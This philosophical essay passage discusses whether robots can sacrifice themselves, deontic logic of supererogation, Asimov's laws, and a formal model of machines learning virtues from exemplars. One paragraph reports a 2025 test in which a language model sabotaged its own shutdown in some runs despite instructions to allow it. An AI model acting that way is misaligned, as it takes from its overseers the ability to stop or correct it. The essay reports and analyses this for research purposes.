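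### When the sacrifice is what the agent most wants

Overvold's main purpose was to attack a popular theory of well-being, which holds that what is best for people is whatever they would most want if they were fully informed. He describes a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. The father's only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. This seems an obvious case of self-sacrifice. But because the father acted voluntarily, he did what he most wanted, and he knew the consequences. The theory therefore implies that his death was best for him. The same reasoning applies to every informed, voluntary act, so the theory makes self-sacrifice impossible.

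The argument fits robots even better than people, because many planning programs really do choose whichever action their utility function ranks highest. If the highest-ranked action is by definition what is good for the robot, then a robot that chooses to go under the beam is always acting in its own interest.

In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) replies that Overvold's argument defeats only one of two forms of desire theory. In that form, the best life for an agent is the one it now prefers after surveying its possible lives. Heathwood instead adds up the satisfied and frustrated desires within each life, including desires the agent doesn't have yet. If the father lived, he would feel guilty for a while, get over it, and satisfy many other desires over the following decades. The longer life is therefore better for him, though he prefers the shorter one.

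A robot's goals can be added up in the same way. Suppose its one strong goal, weighted 100, is that the two people under the beam live. If it survived, it would later acquire and achieve 500 minor goals, weighted 1 each. Going under the beam achieves only the strong goal, for a score of 100. Staying out frustrates that goal but achieves the others, for a score of −100 + 500 = 400. A robot that acts on its present goals goes under and ends up 300 worse off, so self-sacrifice is possible.

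Heathwood argues that a fully informed agent could choose the life that satisfies fewer of its desires. In his example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in decadence and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care about that either. She knows the first life would satisfy her better, but she picks the second because she is benevolent now.

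A harder case for Heathwood is Alice, who spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen even though she would love to go dancing. She could leave at any time, so apparently she wants to be there more than at the disco, and she seems to lose nothing by staying. Heathwood replies that we have to measure the evening of dancing by the desires she would have had during it, such as for a particular song or dance partner, and these might have been stronger than any desire she had at the soup kitchen.

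Mariqueo-Russell proposes instead that desires don't always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Someone who sacrifices herself may be acting on a weaker, altruistic desire and frustrating a stronger one. This is plausible for people, but it wouldn't solve the problem for a typical planner, which uses a single number for both a goal's strength and its influence on what the robot does.

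### What could a robot lose?

The calculation with 500 goals depends on the assumption that a program's goals are the kind of desires that matter to well-being. According to Mariqueo-Russell, Heathwood has since argued that, of the states that motivate behavior, only desires involving genuine attraction, such as enthusiasm or excitement, count. A robot that feels no enthusiasm would then have no well-being to lose. Mariqueo-Russell objects that people with mild anhedonia, who feel little excitement about anything, still have desires that affect how well their lives go. The objection is good, but if every motivating state counts, a chess program with the goal of winning might also have well-being, and quitting in the middle of a game would harm it.

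Bringsjord believes that robots can't be persons, because persons must have subjective awareness and robots can't have it. In *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) invite skeptics to treat this as an assumption of the lab's work. If robots lack subjective awareness, and well-being consists of pleasure or felt desires, then Rensselaer's robots have nothing to sacrifice, and the robot under the beam is always in the same position as the man with the spare theater ticket.

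Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath treats whether a robot has anything to sacrifice as a choice for its designers. She doubts that any coherent ethics would make it right to give AI moral standing, and concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations. By that standard, the makers of a rescue robot should ensure that its destruction would be only a financial loss.

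Even if a robot has a welfare, backup copies make it unclear how much it sacrifices. Suppose its owners save its program and memory every midnight, the beam crushes it at noon, and they install the saved copy in a new body. If the restored robot is the same individual, it has lost a body and twelve hours of memories, which a person might also lose to a concussion. If it is a different individual, the original robot lost everything. Philosophers disagree about similar cases involving people, and an engineer can't settle the question by inspecting the files.

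Self-sacrifice also depends on what the robot believes about its copy, because the robot must foresee the loss. Suppose the robot doesn't know that its backup failed last night. If it goes under the beam expecting to wake up in a new body, it is permanently lost, which is terrible but not a self-sacrifice. A robot that doesn't know it has a backup makes the opposite mistake. It wakes up the next day, although it was willing to give itself up.

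### A price for the wreck

The formal model can avoid all these questions. C2 and C4 require only a negative number for the robot's destruction, and programmers can supply one, as with r in the beam example. The version of DCEC that Bringsjord and Giancola present has a built-in function, "payoff", which assigns a number to an agent performing a type of action at a given moment.

This makes the logic usable today, whether or not machines have welfare, but the logic no longer represents whose loss it is. The utility function in the double-effect model takes a fact and a time as inputs, but not the individual whose well-being is being measured. If the robot is carrying a rented generator worth as much as itself, C2 treats the two losses alike. The value assigned to the robot's loss may also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. If the owners buy insurance and therefore set r to 0, the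 model no longer contains any harm, and the robot's self-sacrifice counts as an ordinary rescue.

The number also creates a problem for the overseers, because it makes ordering the robot under the beam a violation of C4. Yet the usual reason for having a rescue robot is to spare people. One could count the destruction as a harm when the robot volunteers and as a mere loss when somebody sends it, but anyone who did so would be admitting that the number doesn't measure harm to the robot.

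The Rensselaer lab was more explicit about a similar gap in its work on akrasia, or weakness of will. The definition that Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce has eight conditions, including that the agent believes it ought to do one thing, does something incompatible because it wants to, and later believes it should have done the first thing. The desire must "override" the belief, and the lab concedes that it models this purely mechanically, without the surge of emotion that people feel. It therefore says that a badly built robot could suffer from an "intellectual" version of akrasia. DDE* could similarly be described as a model of intellectual self-sacrifice. It covers the reasoning of an agent that sacrifices itself, which is what an overseer needs to predict, but not whether the agent loses anything.

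### Permitted, required or beyond duty

In an example by the philosopher J. O. Urmson, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Urmson thought the act was clearly good, but that the soldier had no duty to do it and no superior could decently have ordered him to. Such acts are supererogatory. Archer gives two conditions that most philosophers accept: a supererogatory act is neither required nor forbidden, and it is morally better than the minimum that morality demands.

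A common explanation of why nobody has to jump on a grenade is that the sacrifice would be too great. If that is right, the soldier's excuse doesn't apply to a robot with no welfare. Such a robot sacrifices nothing by going under the beam, so doing so could be a duty as long as the robot isn't needed more elsewhere.

Archer rejects the common explanation because he thinks some supererogatory acts involve no sacrifice. In one example he discusses, a shopper buys a book, gets a second copy free, and gives it to a friend, which is kind but hardly a duty. Defenders of the common explanation can reply that carrying the extra book is a small sacrifice, and that if it were a free e-book, the shopper ought to pass it on. Archer admits that intuitions about such trivial cases are weak.

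The robot's job is a further reason to treat the rescue as a duty. Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, limits his discussion of supererogatory self-sacrifice to people who save strangers, have no professional role and aren't otherwise responsible for the rescue. A robot built to pull people out of collapsed buildings does not fit that description. However, few people think that human rescuers' professional duties require them to accept certain death.

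Bringsjord proposed an ethical hierarchy that includes acts beyond duty. Traditional deontic logic sorts acts into forbidden, neutral and obligatory. The hierarchy adds supererogatory acts, which range from the merely civil to the heroic, and suberogatory acts, which are bad but not forbidden. He arrived at it by asking whether robots can be more moral than humans. If ethics consisted only of obligations, a robot that met all of them could not be morally improved, and a hero would rank no higher than someone who only kept the rules. He therefore considers it inadequate to focus on robots' legal obligations, and he finds most deontic logics too inexpressive to describe good conduct by robots or people.

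In *Doing Well Enough*, McNamara makes a similar complaint precise. The traditional framework cannot distinguish what morality demands from what it recommends. It can express that an act is optional, but not whether the act is optional because it is heroic or because it doesn't matter, like the choice of which shoe to put on first. It also cannot express the least that morality allows.

McNamara's solution uses possible worlds in two ways at once. It divides them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and it also ranks them from worse to better. Take a human rescuer at the beam, with three possible worlds:

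| World | What she does | Acceptable? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Radios for a crew, then holds up the beam and dies; the two people live | yes | best |
| B | Radios for a crew and waits outside; the two people die | yes | middle |
| C | Walks away without telling anyone | no | worst |

An act is obligatory if she does it in every acceptable world, so she must radio for the crew. It is permissible if she does it in at least one, so she may hold up the beam. She does the minimum in the lowest-ranked acceptable world, B, where she doesn't hold up the beam. An act is supererogatory if it is permissible but incompatible with doing the minimum, so holding up the beam goes beyond her duty. By contrast, Åqvist's system E would oblige her to die, because she dies in A, the only best world.

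The full framework distinguishes twelve kinds of act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Supererogation in deontic logic*, Mares and McNamara (1997) gave complete axioms for three versions of the semantics, so everything valid in them can be proved. But a prover can't determine which worlds are acceptable. If a robot has nothing to lose, its overseers could reasonably class B as unacceptable, which would make holding up the beam an obligation.

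Adding heroism to DCEC takes more than a new symbol, because the reasoner derives intentions only from duties. If a robot's overseers classified going under the beam as supererogatory, the robot would be allowed to go but would never derive an intention to do so. To make the robot attempt the rescue, the overseers could make it a duty, which binds the robot, or give the robot another source of intentions, such as a virtue.

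### Asimov's ranking

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he set out in the 1942 story "Runaround", treat self-sacrifice as a duty. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The results differ from those of DDE*, here with a threshold of 0.5:

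| Case | Asimov's laws | DDE* |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are under the beam, and r is 1 | the robot must go | the robot may go |
| One person is under the beam, and r is 1 | the robot must go | the robot may not go |
| A stray dog is under the beam, and nobody has given an order | the robot may not go | depends on the value of the dog |
| A bored owner orders the robot into a furnace | the robot must go | the robot may not go |

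The furnace case is the strongest reason to prefer DDE*. Under Asimov's laws, a robot must obey any order that harms no human, even a pointless one that destroys the robot. The dog case shows a different weakness in those laws, because a robot that must preserve itself whenever no human is involved can't be generous to animals. But Asimov's laws avoid an awkward result of DDE*, which forbids a robot worth as much as a person from saving just one person.

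Asimov saw that a strict ranking is hard to build. In "Runaround", an expensive robot has an unusually strong third law, and its operator casually orders it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The second and third laws balance at a certain distance from the pool, so the robot circles the pool at that distance. The makers of Winfield's dithering robot nicknamed it "Asimovian". Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper judged Winfield's robot ethical in a limited, consequentialist sense.

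### A medal for a droid

K-2SO, a droid in the Star Wars film *Rogue One*, holds off attackers until they destroy it, so that its companions can finish their mission. In *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?*, Dan Maurer, a lawyer who has served in combat, asks what soldiers would owe such a comrade. He imagines J.O.E., a droid assigned to an infantry squad. J.O.E. carries the squad's heavy equipment, stands guard all night and can tell a dirty joke. But it can't disobey its programming, desert or quit, and it feels neither pain nor fear.

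Maurer cites Aristotle's view that courage lies between rashness and cowardice, and that people become brave by training themselves to endure terrors. J.O.E. has no terrors to endure and would hold its position under fire for the same reason it would carry a crate, so "courage" seems the wrong word for either action. Whether J.O.E. can have honor is less clear, because honor depends partly on the people who give it. Maurer notes that under the military ethos, soldiers must never leave a fallen comrade, regardless of what the comrade can feel. He leaves open whether this duty extends to J.O.E., but suspects that soldiers might one day bleed for droids and cry over them.

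That would be a bad outcome if J.O.E. has nothing to lose. Suppose a soldier would certainly die dragging it out of the line of fire. The gain is r − 1, so DDE* permits the rescue only if the droid is worth more than one and a half human lives. Soldiers who honor the droid as a comrade may forget this during a firefight and try to save it anyway.

In *But Does It Hurt?*, Peter Murphy argues that an act can be among the morally best without any self-sacrifice, but that only agents who sacrifice themselves deserve the highest praise. On this view, J.O.E.'s act could be as good as a human soldier's, but only the human would deserve the medal.

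Smilansky's puzzle about heroes also looks different for robots. He argues that someone who dies to save one stranger may be making a mistake, because the world loses a person of rare moral worth and keeps an ordinary one. A robot's good disposition is in its program, so the disposition survives the robot's destruction if the rest of the fleet runs the same program.

### What people expect of a robot

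In a 2015 study by Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues, people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person for several. The study included two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the scenario, a runaway train in a coal mine was about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one. Most participants thought the repairman was permitted to switch the train, but they blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing.

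In 2016 the group found the same asymmetry between human and robot when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when it showed a humanoid one. People therefore don't seem to apply one set of norms to all robots, and a manufacturer might change what the public demands of a robot by making it look more human.

In all these experiments, the robot can sacrifice somebody else but not itself, so the results don't show whether people would expect it to sacrifice itself. Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats Without Heroes*, suggest that a robot's extraordinary abilities may change how people apply norms to it, including the norm of self-sacrifice. If the repair robot could have stopped the train with its own body, participants might have blamed it whichever track it chose.

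### Accepting shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down. It gave them a series of simple math problems and warned them that their computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it, while the Claude and Gemini models in the test complied. Compliance is valuable for safety, but it isn't self-sacrifice, because stopping a session leaves the model's files intact and benefits nobody else. A model that stops because of an instruction also may not have represented any loss or any reason to accept one. Sabotage is equally weak evidence that a model has something to lose, since a program trained to finish tasks may remove whatever interrupts them. A test of self-sacrifice would have to offer the model a real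 alternative, require its permanent deletion to help someone, and check whether its choice changes when the deletion would help nobody.

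## How could a machine learn a virtue from someone it admires?

A virtue could give a robot a reason to act other than duty, and people acquire virtues largely by imitating others. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) models a small part of this process in DCEC. In the model, a machine admires what somebody does, takes that person as an exemplar, works out that person's habits, and adopts them.

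### Persons like that

The model is based on the work of the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010) starts from a theory of language by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. For thousands of years, people used the word "gold" correctly without knowing what distinguishes gold from other elements, because "gold" means, roughly, whatever is the same element as *that*, where the speaker points to a piece of it. "Water" works the same way, and chemists discovered only later that it was H₂O. "Hammer", by contrast, refers to whatever fits a description that speakers already know.

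Zagzebski proposes that "good person" works like "gold". Good persons are persons like *that*, where one might point to Confucius or Francis of Assisi. People pick out these exemplars through the emotion of admiration, so they don't need a definition of goodness first. She then defines the other moral terms by reference to exemplars:

- A virtue is a trait we admire in an admirable person.
- A right act is the one that an admirable person would take the balance of reasons to favor.
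- A duty is an act that an admirable person would feel compelled to do, and would feel guilty for not doing.
- A good state of affairs is one that admirable persons aim at.
- A good life is one that admirable persons desire.

Stories, biographies and psychological studies can reveal what makes exemplars good, as chemistry revealed what makes something water. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, admits that exemplars may have no deep structure in common, which would make "good person" a term more like "tasty drink" than like "water".

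Admiration can be mistaken, so Zagzebski trusts it only if it survives reflection and criticism by others. She compares it to eyesight and memory, which aren't guaranteed to be accurate either. She warns that a moral theory is more like a map of the world than a street map, and that hers does not by itself produce a manual for decisions. A robot needs something close to a manual, so anyone who programs the theory has to fill in much that she left open.

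### Why not a simpler definition?

Govindarajulu and colleagues first considered an account by the philosopher Thomas Hurka that looks easier to program. It starts with a given set of good and bad states of affairs. Loving a good state or hating a bad one is a virtue, and loving a bad state or hating a good one is a vice. Virtues then count as good states and vices as bad ones, so the definition also applies to them. If Ann's recovery is good, Bob's gladness about it is virtuous, and so is Carla's gladness that Bob is glad.

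Govindarajulu and colleagues rejected Hurka's account for three reasons. It may miss central aspects of virtue, they did not see how to automate it, and nobody had shown that it differs from consequentialism, which also starts from good and bad states. Its logic also has some odd results. Hiller (2012) notes in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account* that it leads Hurka to argue that some states are both good and evil. Govindarajulu and colleagues think such technical problems can be fixed. Their worry about consequentialism is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to their own model.

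They don't claim that virtue ethics is the best theory for machines, only that virtuous robots might be easier for people to understand and interact with. The argument relies on Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, which tries to pin down what every virtue ethicist has to defend. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, the preprint of the 2019 paper, quote all nine of Alfano's conditions:

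1. Acquirability: a person who isn't virtuous can acquire some of the virtues.
2. Stability: someone who has a virtue now will, other things being equal, have it later.
3. Consistency: someone with a virtue responds to the reasons that go with it in most contexts.
4. Access: it is possible to find out what the virtues are.
5. Normativity: it is better to have a virtue than not, and better to have more of them.
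6. Real saints: the human population includes a non-negligible number of saints.
7. Explanatory power: a person's virtues sometimes help to explain what the person does.
8. Predictive power: they also help to predict it.
9. Egalitarianism: almost anyone can reliably act in accordance with virtue.

The conditions that matter for robots are stability, consistency, explanatory power and predictive power. People who know that a robot is honest can expect it, without reading its program, to tell the truth tomorrow as well as today, and to strangers as well as to its owner. This is plausible, but Govindarajulu and colleagues present it as a feeling rather than something they have shown. A robot with a short list of published rules might be just as easy to predict.

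### The model piece by piece

The model needs a definition of admiration, a way to represent traits, and a way to learn them from very few observations. It starts with ν(e, t), the utility of an event e at time t. This is the utility of everything the event starts, minus the utility of everything it ends, up to the horizon H. It is the same sum as in condition F2 of the double-effect model, applied here to any event.

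For admiration, Govindarajulu and colleagues adapted the OCC model of emotion, which Andrew Ortony, Allan Collins and Gerald Clore published in 1988 and which many computer scientists use. It describes 22 types of emotion as short-lived responses to events. Admiration is approval of someone else's praiseworthy action. In DCEC, the formula holds(admires(a, b, α), t) means that a admires b's action α at time t. It is true if and only if two conditions are met:

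- Θ(a, t′). Agent a was pleased at t′, the time of the action.
- B(a, t, φ), where φ combines four statements: b is somebody other than a, t′ is earlier than t, b performed α at t′, and the action's utility ν is greater than 0.

The symbol Θ stands for being pleased, which the model leaves undefined. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018), an earlier version, explains that Θ allows for differences in temperament. If Θ always holds, events easily sway the agent, and if it never holds, the agent has no emotions.

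The remaining definitions build on admiration. Let l be the learner and e now a possible exemplar:

- A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩ of a situation and an action type. An agent has it as an m-trait if there are at least m situations in which the agent performed an action of type α, and σ is the generalization of those situations. The formula τ combines the two, and Trait(τ, a) means that a has the trait.
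- Exemplar(e, l) ↔ ∃!n t ∃α holds(admires(l, e, α), t). The learner takes e as an exemplar after admiring e a certain number of times, possibly for different actions.
- LearnTrait(l, τ, t) ↔ ∃e [Exemplar(e, l) ∧ B(l, t, Trait(τ, e))]. The learner acquires any trait that it believes an exemplar has.
- LearnTrait(l, ⟨σ, α⟩, t) → (σ → happens(action(l, α), t)). Once the learner has acquired a trait, it performs the action whenever it is in the situation.
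- Vₙ(s) ↔ ∃≥n a: Exemplar(s, a). An agent is virtuous if at least n agents take it as an exemplar.
- Gₙ(τ) ↔ ∃≥n a: Trait(τ, a). A trait is a virtue if at least n agents have it.

### Learning from two examples

People can learn a virtue from one or a few instances, and Govindarajulu and colleagues doubt that methods that need many examples can capture this. They use generalization instead, and suggest doing it by anti-unification, a technique for finding the pattern that several expressions share. Anti-unification compares two expressions position by position, keeps whatever matches, and replaces whatever differs with a variable. If the same pair of differing terms comes up again, it gets the same variable.

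Generalizing likes(jill, jack) and likes(jill, jim) gives likes(jill, x), because only the second name differs. Replacing x with jack or jim gives back the originals. A higher-order version of this method can also replace relations with variables. From likes(jill, jack) and loves(jill, jim) it produces P(jill, x), which means only that Jill stands in some relation to somebody.

Now suppose that a seller truthfully reports the condition of a new lamp and an old chair:

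1. holds(state(lamp, new)) → utters(state(lamp, new))
2. holds(state(chair, old)) → utters(state(chair, old))
3. The shared pattern is holds(state(x, y)) → utters(state(x, y)).

The variable x replaces the pair "lamp" and "chair" in both halves of the rule, and y replaces "new" and "old". Reusing the variables makes this a rule of honesty. If the second half used different variables, the rule would only require saying something about the condition of some item, which a liar also does.

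Anti-unification also keeps everything else that the examples share. Suppose an inspector was standing nearby on both occasions. If the descriptions of both scenes mention the inspector, the learner acquires the habit of telling the truth when an inspector is present. Otherwise, it learns to tell the truth everywhere. Whoever chooses what the descriptions include therefore strongly influences which virtue the machine learns.

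The formal definition of generalization also has a problem. A set of formulas generalizes others if it proves all of them. This works for whole rules, since "be honest when talking with anyone" proves both "be honest when talking with Jack" and "be honest when talking with Jill". But the definition of a trait generalizes the situations separately from the actions. A situation that proves both "talking with Jack" and "talking with Jill" is one in which both conversations are happening, so the definition, read literally, would require the learner to be honest only when talking with both at once. Anti-unifying whole rules, as in the example of the lamp and the chair, avoids this.

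### An honest seller

Govindarajulu and colleagues extended ShadowProver with the new definitions and ran one small simulation. In a marketplace, sellers can report truthfully or falsely whether their goods are new or old. Seller a has one new item and one old item and reports both correctly, while agent d observes. From this, d learns the following trait:

⟨B(d, t, holds(x, t) ∧ ν(utter(x), t) > 0), utter(x)⟩

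If d believes that x is true and that saying so has positive utility, d says it. When somebody then asks about a third item, u, which is old, d answers that it is old. The prover took 3.6 seconds.

However, the programmers supplied most of what led to this answer. The printed input contains these premises:

- The learner believes that the seller knew the condition of both items.
- The seller's two reports were perceived. (A comment in the listing credits d with these perceptions, but the formulas credit the seller.)
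- The learner already believes that item u is old.
- The learner admires the seller, which the text describes as taking the seller to be an exemplar.

The simulation tested only the last part of the model, in which the learner generalizes from two observations and applies the result to a new case. The input contains no utilities and nothing about whether d was pleased, so the program never worked out that the seller deserved admiration or counted how often d had felt it. The pattern was also easy to find, because the programmers chose a vocabulary in which "the item is old" and "says that the item is old" already contain the same expression.

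The May 2018 version has a similar example with broken and unbroken goods but does not report running a prover. Its learned trait is ⟨holds(x, t), happens(utter(x), t)⟩. Read literally, this trait would make a robot announce every fact about the world. The 2019 version prevents that with its conditions about belief and utility.

### Formulas that differ from the text

In two places, the formulas don't match the prose around them, and the published version has the same mismatches as the preprint. According to the text, a virtue is a trait that at least n *virtuous* agents have, but the formula counts agents of any kind. If n is 100 and 100 sellers habitually lie about their goods, lying is a virtue. It is easy to add the missing condition:

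Gₙ(τ) ↔ ∃≥n a: (Vₙ(a) ∧ Trait(τ, a))

The text also defines an exemplar as someone who triggers admiration "n times or more", but the formula uses ∃!n, which normally means that there are exactly n. If n is 3, a seller would stop being an exemplar once the learner admired them a fourth time. Replacing the symbol with ∃≥n, which the definition of a virtuous agent already uses, would fix this.

Even with that change, the formula counts moments rather than good deeds. Suppose the learner sees a rescue on Monday. Beliefs persist in DCEC, so on Tuesday and Wednesday the learner still believes the rescue took place. As long as it also believes the rescue's utility is positive, its admiration holds on those days too. One good deed could therefore supply all three admirations, although the OCC model describes emotions as short-lived. Counting separate actions would be closer to the text.

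A change in the definition of a trait matters more than these slips. In the May 2018 version, an agent had a trait only if it performed the action in a large fraction of the situations where it had alternatives. The 2019 definition requires only that it performed the action in m situations, whatever it did in the others. If m is 2, a seller who has told the truth twice and lied two hundred times has the trait of honesty. Restoring the earlier condition would solve this, but the observer would then have to track the occasions when the seller could have told the truth and didn't.

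### Is this still virtue ethics?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtue ethicists refuse to define virtue in terms of anything more fundamental, while consequentialists define virtues as traits that yield good consequences. By that standard, the model is consequentialist. It defines admiration in terms of utilities, exemplars in terms of admiration, and virtuous agents in terms of exemplars. Zagzebski works in the opposite order, defining a good state of affairs as one that exemplars aim at. Govindarajulu and colleagues objected that Hurka's account may just be consequentialism, but this objection applies at least as strongly to their own.

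The difference affects whom a machine can admire. *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective* (Stueber 2023) gives the example of a police officer who dies trying to save a drowning child. If the child drowns too, the attempt did no good, so nobody in the model can admire it. But a thief who happens to knock somebody clear of a falling beam while running away has done something with positive utility, and a pleased onlooker can admire the thief for it.

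Even a successful sacrifice can have a negative ν. When a human rescuer dies holding up the beam, ν includes her death but, as with the trolley switch, not the two deaths she prevents. The modeler can make the same repair as in the trolley case, or add a fluent such as "the two people are safe" and give it a positive value. Even then, the May 2018 version would have ruled out admiring her, because it required an admired action to have no bad effects. Dropping that requirement was an improvement, at least for a machine meant to learn from heroes.

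Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of the utilities for future work. One could try to take them from exemplars, in keeping with Zagzebski's theory, but the machine needs the utilities to find exemplars in the first place. Its overseers could avoid this circularity by naming a few exemplars themselves. Govindarajulu and colleagues did this in their simulation, where they stipulated that d admires the seller. In that respect, the simulation is closer to Zagzebski's idea of pointing to exemplars than the definitions are.

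Philosophers have raised a similar problem for exemplarism itself. Kant argued that nobody can derive morality from examples, because one must first use moral principles to judge whether an example is fit to serve as a model. Zagzebski replies that admiration gives people access to exemplars before they have any moral concepts. Stueber doubts this because people also admire athletes, scholars and the rich, and they seem to need some prior idea of moral perfection to tell the morally admirable from the rest. Kant's claim holds by construction in the formal model, because no example can count until somebody has supplied the utilities.

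Stueber also argues that admiration comes too late in childhood to be the basis of morality. By the age of three, children can tell moral norms from conventions, and they know that hitting someone would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. They understand acts beyond duty only later. If this is the right order for machines too, a designer should give a robot its prohibitions first and let it copy admired people only within them. The 2019 model does not prevent a robot from learning a forbidden habit.

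### The popular fraud

Admiration requires only the belief that an action did good, and that belief can be false. For example, a fund manager might pay early investors with later investors' money, and each payment would look like a good deed to the person who receives it. If n is 3 and three investors each admire three payments, then with the formulas corrected to mean "at least", the manager is an exemplar to all three and therefore a virtuous agent.

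Raising n helps very little. A threshold of a thousand would still admit a fraudulent manager with a thousand devoted followers, even if a million other people despised the manager. The model ignores contempt, though Zagzebski gives it an important role as the opposite of admiration. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, a review of Zagzebski's book of that name, Birondo (2017) warns that her theory had better not settle disagreements between cultures by "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll". The formal definition of a virtuous agent is a kind of poll, because it depends on the number of admirers.

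Zagzebski would say that admiration for the manager wouldn't survive reflection and criticism. Stueber doubts that this is much protection, because people tend to trust and agree with members of their own group. Most of the world considered Hitler a monster, but that would not have impressed Nazis who didn't trust most of the world. In 2010 Zagzebski conceded that a whole community could be so wrong about its exemplars that its concept of the good was mistaken. In 2013 she was more confident, arguing that people can't be wrong about most exemplars, just as they can't be wrong about most water. If one group always pointed to brutal and greedy people when it said "good person", she would conclude that it meant something different by "good". She may be right about the word, but that wouldn't help a robot being trained by such a group.

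The model makes it even harder to recover from a mistake. Govindarajulu and colleagues recognize that who counts as an exemplar can change over time, but their Exemplar formula doesn't include a time. And since beliefs in DCEC are permanent, an investor who reads about the manager's arrest still believes that the payments did good. One improvement would be to require knowledge instead of belief, as DDE* does when an agent sacrifices itself. The investors' admiration would then not count, because their belief was false. They could not have known this at the time, but an investigator could later establish that the belief was false and remove the trait from any robot that had copied it.

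Real exemplars also have traits nobody should copy. Birondo discusses Leopold Socha, one of Zagzebski's heroes. Socha was a sewer inspector and former thief who hid people from the Nazis in his city's sewers for months, at great risk to himself. At first he helped them only because they paid him. In the formal model, a learner who takes Socha as an exemplar acquires every trait it believes he has, so it would learn to charge for rescues as well as to carry them out. Zagzebski says that a person who is admirable in some respect is worth imitating in *that* respect. The formula could include this restriction by requiring the learner to have admired actions of the type it copies.

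### Habits and reasons

Suppose one seller tells the truth because buyers have a right to it, and another because the market fines liars. Both have the same trait, since a trait contains only a situation and a type of action, but only the first seller is honest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an honest person treats "That would be a lie" as a strong reason not to say something. She also prefers honest friends, brings up her children to be honest, and isn't amused by certain stories about successful tricksters. A habit of correctly reporting the condition of goods is a very small part of honesty.

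The trait that d learned isn't quite honesty, even within the marketplace, because d speaks only if it believes that speaking has positive utility. Suppose the truth about a scratched table would save the buyer $10 and cost the seller $10. If these are the only effects and dollars count equally, the utility is zero, so the trait gives d no reason to answer. The trait doesn't make d lie, but an honest seller would tell the buyer about the scratch.

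DCEC could represent reasons better than this example does. A situation can include any formulas, so it could include the seller's desire that the buyer not be deceived. A learner might then notice that the seller tells the truth whenever the seller has this desire. But copying the trait would only teach the learner to tell the truth when it has such a desire itself, and wouldn't give it the desire. In her 2017 book, Zagzebski defines a virtue as a deep and lasting acquired trait that includes both a disposition to have a certain emotion, which directs action toward an end, and reliable success in reaching that end. The learned trait includes no emotion or end. Admiration leads the learner to copy the seller, but it plays no part in what the learner does afterward.

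The model also leaves out intention, since a learner with the trait just performs the action. This makes the model hard to combine with the doctrine of double effect, because F3a requires proof that the agent intends some good effect. If a robot that had learned courage from a firefighter broke a door to reach a child, the model would not show what the robot intended, so the rescue would fail F3a. Combining the two models would require a rule that gives the learner the exemplar's aim as well as the habit.

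Another difficulty is that learned traits allow no exceptions. If a robot has learned both to answer questions truthfully and to keep patients' secrets, and somebody asks about a patient, the formulas imply that it does both. People use practical wisdom to resolve such conflicts. *Rethinking emulation*, a June 2025 article, argues that Zagzebski's account of admiration can't explain how anyone develops practical wisdom, and proposes a two-step theory of role modeling instead.

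Learners also differ from their exemplars. *Following the Wrong Example* recounts how John and Joel Rechlitz, two off-duty firefighters in Milwaukee, jumped into a burning car to help a mother and her children, and were badly burned. Other witnesses called for help or looked for ways to put out the fire. These witnesses would be better models for a robot with a plastic body and weak arms. Zagzebski advises people in a similar position to begin by imitating someone better than they are, but not so much better that they can't see how to get there. She also recommends acquiring an exemplar's traits before copying particular acts, because the same act can have a different moral value when a foolish person performs it.

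### Does anyone have a stable character?

All of this assumes that exemplars have stable traits for a machine to learn. The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman defend situationism, the view that character explains and predicts little of what people do because situations have a much stronger influence. Alfano points out that a truly generous person should respond to other people's needs regardless of background noise, smells, bystanders, or being in a hurry. If such things largely determine who helps, an observer who attributes a kind act to kindness is probably mistaken.

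Some defenders of Aristotle reply that a virtuous person responds to the reasons in each case, so her actions should vary. That may answer the critics, but it is a problem for a learner that looks for one type of action across many situations. Alfano considers most of the standard defenses unsuccessful and suggests using situational influences to get people to act as if they were virtuous, which he calls "factitious virtue".

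Exemplarists could also reply that they need only a few people of exceptional character. Alfano agrees that the situationist challenge doesn't apply to the claim that there are real saints, and adds that anyone who adopts Zagzebski's theory must accept that claim. The evidence that such saints exist is thin. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues interviewed 25 winners of a national award for volunteering and 25 comparable people who hadn't won it. The winners were more committed both to their own interests and to those of their communities, and were better at integrating the two. But interviews don't show how people behave under pressure, and Alfano notes that a proper test would require systematically tempting and tormenting the supposed saints.

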